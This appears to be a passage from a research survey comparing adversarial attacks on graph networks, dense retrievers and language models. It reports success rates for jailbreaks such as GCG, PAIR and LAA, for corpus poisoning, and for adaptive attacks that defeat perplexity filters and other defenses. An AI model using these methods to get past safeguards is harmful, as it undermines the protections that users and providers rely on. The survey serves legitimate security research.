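Metattack remains a standard test for defenses. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) calls gray-box poisoning of a whole graph a commonly used setting, and adds a white-box test in which the attacker knows the defense. *RGDM* (November 2026), a defense paper, uses Meta-Self with up to 25% of the links changed and calls it the most destructive version of Metattack. MetaDist did more damage than Meta-Self to every defended model that Peng and Xu tried, so a defense tested only against Metattack may be weaker than its results suggest.

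## Do SGADV and AtkSE apply to language models?

Neither method applies directly. Wang and colleagues tested SGADV only on photos of faces, and Liu and colleagues tested AtkSE only on citation networks and linked political blogs. No survey of attacks on language models appears to list either method, and no published study appears to have tried either on text. Surveys use the gray-box category for other attacks. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to images built with a public encoder such as CLIP. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* also includes attackers who know the rules an agent uses to choose its tools.

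The ideas behind the two methods do have counterparts in text, which other researchers developed from work on language.

### What prevents direct use

SGADV changes each pixel value in steps of 0.001, but text can't be changed in such small steps. An attacker could instead make small changes to a text's embedding, then look for a text with the new embedding. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much weaker an attack becomes after that conversion. The attack targeted a GCN that sorts papers by topic, using embeddings of their text as features. The attacker added false papers to the graph.

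When the attacker could give the false papers any embeddings of the right length, the victim's accuracy on the Cora citation network fell from 87.19% to 31.14%. Lei and colleagues then used an inversion model, which writes a text to match a given embedding. The resulting texts' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended ones, and accuracy fell no lower than 71.35%. Keeping the intended embeddings close to those of real papers raised the similarity to 0.67 and cut accuracy to 65.77%. Even then, the drop in accuracy was less than 40% of the drop with freely chosen embeddings, and the texts were incoherent. Their explanation is that real text can produce only a small part of the space of possible embeddings.

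SGADV also needs a victim that makes its decision by comparing embeddings. A chat model writes an answer and has no enrolled item to match. SGADV's steps would work on the image input of a vision-language model, and M-Attack-V2 already does something similar there, but the attacker would then be fooling the image encoder.

AtkSE instead requires a table of links that the attacker can change before the victim trains on it. An ordinary language model trains on sequences of tokens and has no such table. Retraining a surrogate for every change would also take too much computation with a large language model, though it is practical with a small graph network.

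### Matching items the attacker can't see

SGADV brings an image's embedding as close as possible to that of a known photo so that the image also matches an unseen one. The nearest equivalent in text is an attack on dense retrievers. A dense retriever turns a user's query and every stored passage into embedding vectors and returns the passages whose vectors score highest against the query's. Many systems give these passages to a language model, which uses them to write its answer.

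*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) introduced an attack that adds to the collection a few passages written so that their vectors score highly against many queries. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, but it does not change the retriever's training data.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) developed a stronger version in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*. Their attacker has the retriever, including its gradients, and a set of training queries, but doesn't know which queries users will send later. The attacker swaps tokens in a 30-token passage to maximize its average similarity to the training queries.

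The earlier attack shortlists replacements at one random position per step, and it can return to a position where it has already tried every shortlisted replacement. Su and colleagues shortlist the five most promising tokens at each of the 30 positions and test all 150 swaps. If no swap helps, they move on to the next five tokens at each position.

Each test placed one false passage among 10,000 real ones, and the attack succeeded if that passage appeared in the top 20 results for a new query. Against a retriever called ANCE, the reported success rate was 80.92% on queries from Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia. This was 15.24 percentage points higher than the rate for the earlier attack, which uses HotFlip's method. On MS MARCO, a set of questions about web documents, the reported rate was 65.68%, which was 17.44 points higher than the earlier attack's.

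The new attack's reported rate on MS MARCO, 65.68, may be a copying error, because it is identical to the older attack's rate on Natural Questions (80.92 minus 15.24). The size of the collection also matters, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. A real collection may hold millions of passages, many of which could outrank the false passage.

The comparison with SGADV is an analogy, since Su and colleagues build on HotFlip, not on face recognition. Both attackers know the network but not the item to be matched. Neither attack stops at an acceptance threshold. Retrieval doesn't have one, because a passage only has to outrank the others.

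But SGADV targets one person, while the false passage has to match thousands of unrelated questions. In that respect the passage is more like Wang and colleagues' "average face", which matched well under half of the people they tried it on. A passage can do better partly because many retrievers score a match by the dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors as well as their agreement in direction. Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a good answer, at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each answer scores 0.9 on its own query, but a false passage at (2, 2) scores 2 on both queries, although it points 45° away from each. This would not work in face recognition, where the cosine distance ignores length, or against retrievers whose vectors all have the same length.

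*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack that is closer to SGADV. The attacker starts with a real document and produces a false one that shares as few tokens with it as possible but has a very similar embedding. Any query that retrieves the real document should also retrieve the false one. The false documents make no sense, but they resemble natural text more than those from earlier attacks, so they are hard to detect with filters for improbable wording.

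This approach also relaxes a strong assumption. According to *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), the original attack assumes access to a complete set of training queries. Outsiders seldom have a search engine's query logs, but they can often read the documents in its collection.

### How well the gradient predicts a token swap

The token-swap estimate is weak because it relies on the gradient at only one end of a jump. AtkSE corrects the same weakness for links. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack on language models that use retrieval, still uses the token-swap estimate and calls a swap a "discrete jump in embedding space".

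Su and colleagues measured how reliable the estimate is by comparing the gradient's ranking of possible swaps with the true ranking. The gradient's top-ranked swap was the best one only 9% of the time, but it was among the ten best 58% of the time. A random guess from a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens would be the best about 0.003% of the time and among the ten best about 0.03% of the time. The gradient is useful for shortlisting swaps but unreliable for choosing the best one.

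The estimate can be much less informative on other tasks. *ADAPT* describes a search for text that activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, so a swap's rank barely predicted whether it would help. The ranking also favored common tokens. One possible reason for the poor result is that these features are inactive on most text, so they may respond abruptly to a new word. ADAPT takes only about half of its swaps from the gradient's shortlist and draws the rest from words to which the model assigns high probability.

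Averaging the gradient over the jump, as AtkSE does, would work on tokens in theory but take more computation than measuring each swap directly. Su and colleagues need 150 runs of the model to measure the exact effects of their 150 swaps. Averaging over five points per swap would take 750 runs, each with a gradient to compute, and would only approximate those effects. Testing several swaps together, as AtkSE does with links, would mix up their effects, because every token in a 30-token passage can affect how the model processes the others.

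AtkSE's reuse of gradients from earlier rounds is also less useful in these attacks. It evens out differences between retrained surrogates, but an attacker writing a passage for a retriever that has finished training uses the same weights throughout.

No source draws the connection between AtkSE and token swaps, and the two fields seem to have found the same problem separately.

### Graphs whose nodes carry text

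Graph attacks can involve language models when the graph is text-attributed, meaning that each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product description. A language model turns each text into an embedding, and a graph neural network combines the embeddings of linked nodes to classify them. AtkSE could run on such a graph because it needs only links, numerical features and labels. It would still attack the graph neural network, and the language model would only supply the features.

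In *GRAPHTEXTACK*, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) argue that attacks in this setting shouldn't rely on surrogate models like AtkSE's, because a surrogate can't accurately imitate features made by a large language model. Their attack, GraphTextack, queries the victim model instead. They call it black-box, but the attacker sees the probability of every class, which some researchers would call gray-box access.

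GraphTextack adds new nodes before the victim trains and leaves the existing ones alone, much as someone might create fake accounts or upload fake papers. A genetic algorithm chooses which existing nodes each new node links to and which class it should resemble. It scores each option as follows:

score = α × average change in the victim's confidence nearby + β × PageRank of the new node

"Nearby" means within two links, and PageRank measures how central a node is. The weights α and β set the balance between the two parts. The score is a stand-in for the damage the new nodes will do once the victim trains on them.

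Ma and colleagues compared GraphTextack with 12 other attacks on the model One-for-All. The next table shows the model's accuracy. Attacks that add nodes could add up to 5% new nodes, and text attacks could change every node's text. "Simple injection" adds nodes by a fixed rule, without optimizing them.

| Dataset | No attack | Best text attack | Simple injection | Best other injection attack | GraphTextack |
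|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.95% | 74.36% | 72.39% | 62.59% | 62.02% |
| PubMed | 71.65% | 71.78% | 50.97% | 43.10% | 42.05% |
| WikiCS | 76.31% | 74.34% | 69.95% | 60.95% | 61.35% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.44% | 72.13% | 69.27% | 66.67% | 66.61% |
| ogbn-products | 83.51% | 75.45% | 75.29% | 69.51% | 69.05% |

Adding nodes did far more damage than changing text. On PubMed, a network of medical papers, even simple node injection caused about 70% as much accuracy loss as GraphTextack. GraphTextack beat the best other attack by at most about one percentage point, and on WikiCS it was slightly weaker than WTGIA, an attack by Lei and colleagues.

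These results don't support the argument against surrogates very well. On four of the five datasets, the best attack other than GraphTextack was one that Ma and colleagues list as relying on a surrogate. But GraphTextack did benefit from the victim's probabilities. On WikiCS, removing the confidence term raised the victim's accuracy from 61.35% to 66.83%, while removing PageRank raised it only to 61.97%.

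GraphTextack gives each new node features sampled from existing nodes of the chosen class, so it doesn't write any text either. A real attacker would have to find or write a text with suitable features, and Lei and colleagues' first attack lost most of its effectiveness at that step.

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called IMDGA that does change real text. It hides different combinations of words in a node's text to find which words most affect the predictions for that node and its neighbors. A masked language model, which fills in missing words, then suggests replacements, and the attack favors those that leave the victim model least certain. If the node's predicted label still hasn't changed, IMDGA removes links that support the original prediction.

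Fan and colleagues also call their attack black-box and say it uses only limited information such as the model's outputs, but "gray-box" would probably describe the attacker better. They match the masked model to the victim's text encoder, so the attacker apparently has to know which encoder the victim uses. Their rule for choosing links also includes a measure of how strongly one node's features affect another's internal representation, and they define it with derivatives, which an attacker can't read from the outputs.

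IMDGA changed the predictions for 93% to 96% of the attacked nodes on Cora, 93% to 94% on Citeseer and 77% to 86% on PubMed, across five encoders from the BERT family. These rates cover only selected nodes that the victim had classified correctly. With one encoder on PubMed, the attack succeeded on 85.88% of these nodes, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 82.31% to 77.62%. The encoders are much smaller than current chat models.

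Changing words and removing links both contributed to the attack's success. In a separate test on Cora, the full attack succeeded on 91.78% of nodes, and on 66.12% without link removal. With link removal still off, replacing random words instead of important ones lowered the rate to 29.54%. Fan and colleagues compare this last figure with the full attack, but 66.12% is the fairer comparison because link removal was off in both tests. Choosing the right words therefore raised the success rate by about 37 percentage points, and removing links raised it by about 26.

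Lei and colleagues found with WTGIA that an attacker who knows the encoder has a considerable advantage. WTGIA is designed for a victim that represents each text by a bag of words, a list of which vocabulary words appear in it. The attacker uses gradients from a surrogate to choose the words that a false paper should contain, and a language model writes a readable text around them. Because the features are just the presence or absence of words, the attacker can produce a text whose features nearly match the intended ones, which wasn't possible with the inversion attack.

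Lei and colleagues then gave the same false papers to a victim with a different encoder. The inversion attack is designed for GTR, a pretrained language model that produces dense embeddings. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on Cora for one of the five methods they used to place the false papers in the graph.

| False papers | Bag-of-words encoder | GTR encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.48% | 87.19% |
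| From the inversion attack, built for GTR | 84.85% | 66.70% |
| From WTGIA, built for bag of words | 48.32% | 78.15% |

Each attack did most of its damage to the encoder it was built for. A defender who switched from bag of words to GTR would reduce WTGIA's damage from about 38 points to 9 without lowering ordinary accuracy. But the switch would help an attacker who had prepared for GTR, so the defense depends on keeping the encoder secret or changing it after the attacker has written the text.

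A defender can also ask a language model to classify each paper instead of using a graph network. On PubMed, a language model that saw only the paper's own text was right 89.80% of the time, and false neighbors couldn't affect its predictions. On Cora, the same approach scored only 67.90%, because the neighbors' texts contain useful information. Including those texts raised accuracy to 78.64% on the clean graph and 74.81% on the graph with WTGIA's papers, so the attack reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points.

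## How much does each level of access help an attacker?

In principle, extra access can't leave an attacker worse off, because someone with a model's weights can still use an attack that needs only its replies. In measured success rates, however, attacks that use log-probabilities, or only replies, often match or beat attacks that use gradients, because researchers test particular attacks rather than the best possible ones. The largest gain from access in the studies below comes from knowing which defense protects the model.

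Comparing success rates across studies can't show how much each level of access helps an attacker. Chu and colleagues measured a 25% success rate against Llama 3.1 8B for GPTFuzz, an attack that reads only the model's replies, while Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured 90%. The comparisons here therefore come from studies that each used the same victim models, requests and judge for every attacker.

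### Knowing the model but not the defense

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared an attacker who knows the model but not its defense with one who knows both. The tests used three open chat models and 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the attacker could add 20 tokens to each request. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list of refusals.

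Four of the defenses are deterministic, so they treat the same input the same way every time. A perplexity filter blocks improbable text, ICD shows the model examples of refusals, Self-reminder adds safety instructions, and PAT adds text tuned to resist attacks. Two others randomly replace or mask some tokens, and a separate model then repairs the text.

The first attacker developed the extra tokens on the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. The second ran the same attack on the whole defended system. The table shows the share of requests each system refused. Without a defense, all three models refused 0%.

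| Defense | Vicuna, hidden | Vicuna, known | Llama 2, hidden | Llama 2, known | Llama 3, hidden | Llama 3, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 98% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| ICD | 96% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| PAT | 86% | 0% | 98% | 2% | 100% | 0% |
| Random replacement | 92% | 82% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking | 86% | 86% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 80% |

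All four deterministic defenses looked strong while they were hidden from the attacker, but failed once the attacker could target them directly. Chen and colleagues call an attacker who cannot see the defense black-box, even though this attacker has access to the model. Zhang, Luo and Zhang called the same arrangement gray-box in their work on image classifiers.

Some hidden defenses were already weak against other attacks. For example, the perplexity filter on Vicuna refused only 24% of requests under MAC, an attack the researchers also ran on the bare model.

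A more controlled test used Llama 3 8B with the perplexity filter. Both attackers had 100 steps per request and could try up to 512 candidates at each step. The attacker who searched with the filter in place succeeded on 88.0% of requests, compared with 8.0% for the one who searched on the model alone. With a limit of 500 steps, the better-informed attacker succeeded on 99.3%.

The gain came from seeing how each candidate performed after passing through the complete system, not from gradients, which the final version of the attack doesn't use. At 100 steps, this can take 51,200 trials for a single request. Someone with a copy of the system can run them offline, but an outsider would have to send them to the provider, and many providers now limit access to log-probabilities.

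Some of the 88% may not be harmful answers. Park and colleagues compared a similar list of refusal phrases with the labels of three human experts. The list matched the experts' labels on only 62% of replies and counted 53.2% of failed attacks as successes. GPT-4 matched the experts' labels on 92%. The test therefore shows that the filter stopped blocking the attack, but it is a less reliable measure of how often the model then did what the attacker wanted.

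### Replies, probabilities and gradients

Park and colleagues ran three attacks on seven open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. PAIR uses only the victim model's replies, and LAA uses log-probabilities. AutoDAN also uses the model's probabilities, although Park and colleagues call it white-box and Li and colleagues call it gray-box. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated its harmfulness 10 out of 10. Each attack ran at its official settings, so the budgets differed.

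| Model | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 98% | 8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36% | 96% | 82% |

LAA was the strongest attack on six of the seven models. It averaged 69%, compared with 35% for AutoDAN and 10% for PAIR. Park and colleagues label LAA gray-box and AutoDAN white-box, so by their labels the gray-box attack did better than the white-box one. But both attacks use output probabilities, so the gap between them comes mostly from their search methods and the handwritten prompts they start from. The comparison with PAIR is better evidence of how much probabilities help, though LAA's handwritten prompt also works on some models without any search.

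Chu and colleagues' larger study covered 17 attacks, nine models and 160 forbidden questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They allowed up to 50 modification steps per question for most automatic attacks and 500 for GCG and COLD. These two attacks use gradients, so they could run only on the five open models. PAIR has a higher published average (64%, over nine models) than GCG (57%, over five), but GCG was slightly ahead on the five models that both attacked.

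| Attack | Information used | Average on five open models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 39% |
| PAIR | Replies | 53% | 41% |
| GPTFuzz | Replies | 53% | 25% |
| TAP | Replies | 57% | 43% |
| LAA | Log-probabilities | 85% | 55% |
| AutoDAN | Probabilities | 70% | 50% |
| GCG | Gradients | 57% | 48% |
| COLD | Gradients | 45% | 40% |

The models answered 40% of the questions without any attack, because they often discuss some of the forbidden topics, such as political activities, freely. Over that baseline, GCG added about 17 percentage points and COLD only 5. TAP did as well as GCG without access to the model's internals. Log-probabilities seem to have helped, but gradients brought no clear further gain.

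The number of tries also mattered. The Generation Exploitation attack submits the same unchanged question under 50 different generation settings and counts as successful if any reply is harmful. Its success rate averaged 68% on the five open models, higher than that of either gradient attack.

Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 newer models. They used 100 harmful requests, half chosen because models tended to answer them and half because models tended to refuse. GPT-4.1 mini judged the replies. Sixteen of the attacks can work through an ordinary interface, and four need a local copy of the model. They define gray-box access as limited signals such as log-probabilities, but they didn't test it separately.

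Five of the models were open, so all 20 attacks could run on them.

| Model | No attack | Average of 16 interface attacks | Average of 4 local attacks | Best interface attack | Best local attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 48.3% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 52.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
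| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

Local attacks averaged 42.3% and interface attacks 36.8%, a difference of 5.5 points. Only 1.3 points of that difference came from making models answer requests they had previously refused or answered safely, which local attacks did on 22.5% of requests and interface attacks on 21.2%.

The other 4.2 points came from attacks that backfired. A small model that would have answered a plain request may not understand it once an attack has rewritten it as code or in reversed words. Interface attacks backfired on 20.3% of requests and local attacks on 16.1%. The average interface attack made Ministral, the most extreme case, less than half as likely to give a harmful answer.

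The lead also disappeared when Hong and colleagues added defenses. Across those defenses, local attacks succeeded an average of 20.9% of the time and interface attacks 20.8%. Local attacks also used more queries, with an average of 59.3 logged queries per request, while the averages for the groups of interface attacks ranged from 1.0 to 3.4.

Choosing a good attack mattered much more than having a local copy of the model. GPTFuzz was the best interface attack on all five models, and it beat the best local attack on Qwen3 by 19 points. The attacker's own tools also mattered. ABJAttack uses a second language model to help write its prompts, and replacing that second model raised its success rate against Qwen3 from 27% to 61%.

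### Attacks at equal compute

Counting steps treats a cheap step and an expensive one alike. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. They estimate the cost of running a model once over a text as

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Each GCG step runs the victim on 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which the researchers count as three more runs, for a total of 131 before the victim writes a reply. Each step of their template attack picks a known jailbreak format at random and needs only one reply from the victim and a verdict from the judge. PAIR also needs a helper model to rewrite the prompt.

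The researchers used 200 requests from HarmBench, ten random seeds and at most ten steps per attack, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the next table, compute is the average number of operations per request, in trillions, needed to reach a 50% success rate. The last three columns show success after ten steps.

| Model | Templates, compute | PAIR, compute | GCG, compute | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
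|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 | 94% | 97% | 73% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | Not reached | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 | 83% | 75% | 67% |

On the largest Qwen2.5 model, GCG needed about ten times as much compute as PAIR and 18 times as much as the templates. The gap widened with model size. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute GCG needed rose 20-fold, while the compute the templates needed rose less than threefold. An attacker with limited compute would usually have done better with a method that doesn't use the weights.

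Extra safety training can make gradients more useful to an attacker. In SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with such training, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of GCG, which uses gradients, rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that SafeRL was trained on natural-language attacks, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training. So how much gradients help an attacker depends partly on which attacks the developer prepared for.

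Ten steps is a very small budget for GCG. Chu and colleagues allowed it 500, so the table compares the attacks early on and doesn't show what GCG can eventually achieve. The ratios are best treated as approximate because some published totals are lower than the formula gives for even one GCG step, perhaps because the researchers interpolated between budgets. Counting operations also leaves out the difficulty of getting the weights and the risk that a provider will notice the queries.

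### Why more access doesn't always win

Gradients only roughly predict the effect of a token swap, and relying on them can weaken an attack. When Chen and colleagues put gradient-based selection back into their attack on Llama 3 and the perplexity filter, the attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 42.7% with the same number of steps. The three runs with gradient-based selection ranged from 4% to 82%. Many defenses also contain steps that have no useful gradient, such as a filter that either blocks a text or lets it through.

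The way an attacker runs a search can matter more than how much access the attacker has. Chen and colleagues usually started each search from the tokens found for an earlier request. When they started every search from the same fixed tokens instead, success fell to 36.0%, even though the attacker's access was the same. Comparing a well-tuned gray-box attack with a badly tuned white-box one may therefore show little about how much access helps.

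Heavily optimized text is also fragile. An extra space can change how a model splits text into tokens, so the victim model may read a different sequence from the one the attacker optimized. When Chen and colleagues stopped correcting for this, their attack's success rate dropped to 9.3%.

An attack can weaken similarly when it is moved to a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues built GCG strings on a surrogate and tried them on Qwen3 8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose at first and then leveled off, so using more compute on the surrogate wouldn't have helped much. It isn't clear how similar the two models were, because the paper names Tulu 3 8B as the surrogate in one place and Qwen2.5 0.5B in another. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GCG was also weaker when the attacker had only the victim's parent model.

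### Secrecy as protection

If an attack depends on knowing the defense, the model's owner might keep the defense secret. How well this works depends on what is secret and whether the attacker can succeed without knowing it.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, withheld one thing at a time from an attacker. They attacked a small Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of likely answers instead of a single one, rather than a language model. The network estimates a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. In their scenario, a dishonest winery slightly alters the measurements it reports to raise the estimate to 3. The table shows how far the attacks ended from that target at the largest change allowed.

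| What the attacker lacked | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 0 |
| The architecture | About 0 |
| The 4 least informative measurements | 0.43 |
| Two-thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 4 most informative measurements | 1.36 |

Arce and colleagues call the overall loss modest, particularly for an attacker with all the data or the best measurements. That is fair for the first few rows but understates the loss in the last. In an earlier example with the same model, the value started at about 1.4, which was 1.6 below the target. An attacker without the four best measurements would have covered only about 15% of that distance, while hiding the architecture would have achieved almost nothing. The researchers ran each test four times, with small variations on one starting point, so the exact figures are uncertain.

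Keeping information from an attacker may also stop protecting a system once someone finds a better attack. For example, SGADV succeeded almost as often without the enrolled photo as with it.

For the perplexity filter, secrecy was worth a lot while it lasted. Suppose that an attacker learns about the filter with probability p. Using the rates from the controlled test,

expected success = p × 88% + (1 − p) × 8%

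The expected rate is 16% with a 10% chance of discovery and 48% with a 50% chance. These figures are optimistic for the owner, because one person who discovers the filter can share working prompts with others. Perplexity filters are also a well-known defense, so a careful attacker could guess that one is in use and prepare for it without any leak.

Secrecy gives much less protection against someone who can query the deployed system. PAIR and GPTFuzz adjust their prompts based on the system's replies, so an attacker using them can adapt to a defense without knowing what it is. Hong and colleagues tested attacks that adapted in this way on six commercial or hosted models. SmoothLLM, a defense that makes random changes to the prompt, reduced the average attack success rate only from 26.5% to 22.8%. A simple output filter cut it to 2.7%, but did so by blocking so much that accuracy on harmless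 multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 points.

Many encouraging results for defenses probably depend on attackers who didn't adapt. Chu and colleagues found that Prompt-Guard, a small model that screens prompts, cut LAA's average success from 87% to 0%, and that a perplexity filter cut GCG's from 57% to 9%. PAIR still succeeded 16% of the time against eight defenses together. If LAA and GCG had taken the filters into account, their results might have been closer to those of Chen and colleagues' second test. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose adaptive attacks got past 12 published defenses with success rates above 90%, although the original papers on those defenses had reported almost no successful attacks.

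Hiding an ordinary system prompt can even help the attacker. Park and colleagues repeated their system-prompt test of LAA with 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as those for an English tutor or a data analyst. The attacker hadn't prepared for any of the roles, yet LAA's success on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to between 10% and 86%, depending on the role. On Llama 2 13B, it went from 14% to between 4% and 64%.

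Security engineers generally assume that attackers will learn a system's design, and they measure its strength by the effort needed to break it even then. By that standard, the random defenses are more promising than the hidden ones, because an attacker who knows exactly how they work still can't know which tokens they will change next. The random defenses refused 80% to 88% of requests in Chen and colleagues' second test.

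But Chen and colleagues warn that randomness may only have made working attacks harder to find. The protection they could prove was much weaker. For a safety detector built on Llama 3 8B, they proved that random replacement withstands an average of 6.41 changed tokens, but the attacker had 20 to use. The proof also relied on the detector flagging text at a score of just 0.0046%. In a related test, raising that threshold to 10% reduced the guarantee to zero.

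### Access, cost and limits

The table brings together the main comparisons. Success rates are comparable only between rows from the same study and model.

| What the attacker uses | Study and victim | Cost | Success | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known templates | Ehghaghi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 trillion operations to reach 50% | 94% | Filters can learn to recognize familiar formats |
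| Replies (PAIR) | Ehghaghi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9 trillion operations to reach 50% | 97% | Depends on the helper model |
| Gradients (GCG) | Ehghaghi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 trillion operations to reach 50% | 73% | Expensive, and weak with only ten steps |
| Replies (PAIR) | Chu and colleagues, five open models | Up to 50 steps | 53% | Needs repeated queries, which a provider can see |
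| Log-probabilities (LAA) | Chu and colleagues, five open models | Up to 50 steps | 85% | Many providers limit the scores, and its prompts look alike |
| Gradients (GCG) | Chu and colleagues, five open models | Up to 500 steps | 57% | Needs the weights, and produces text that is easy to filter |
| A surrogate's gradients | Ehghaghi and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Up to 10 steps on the surrogate | 15% | More compute doesn't make up for a poor match |
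| The model, but not its defense | Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Up to 100 steps | 8% | The hidden filter blocks most of the text |
| The model and its defense | Chen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Up to 100 steps | 88% | Needs a working copy of the whole system |
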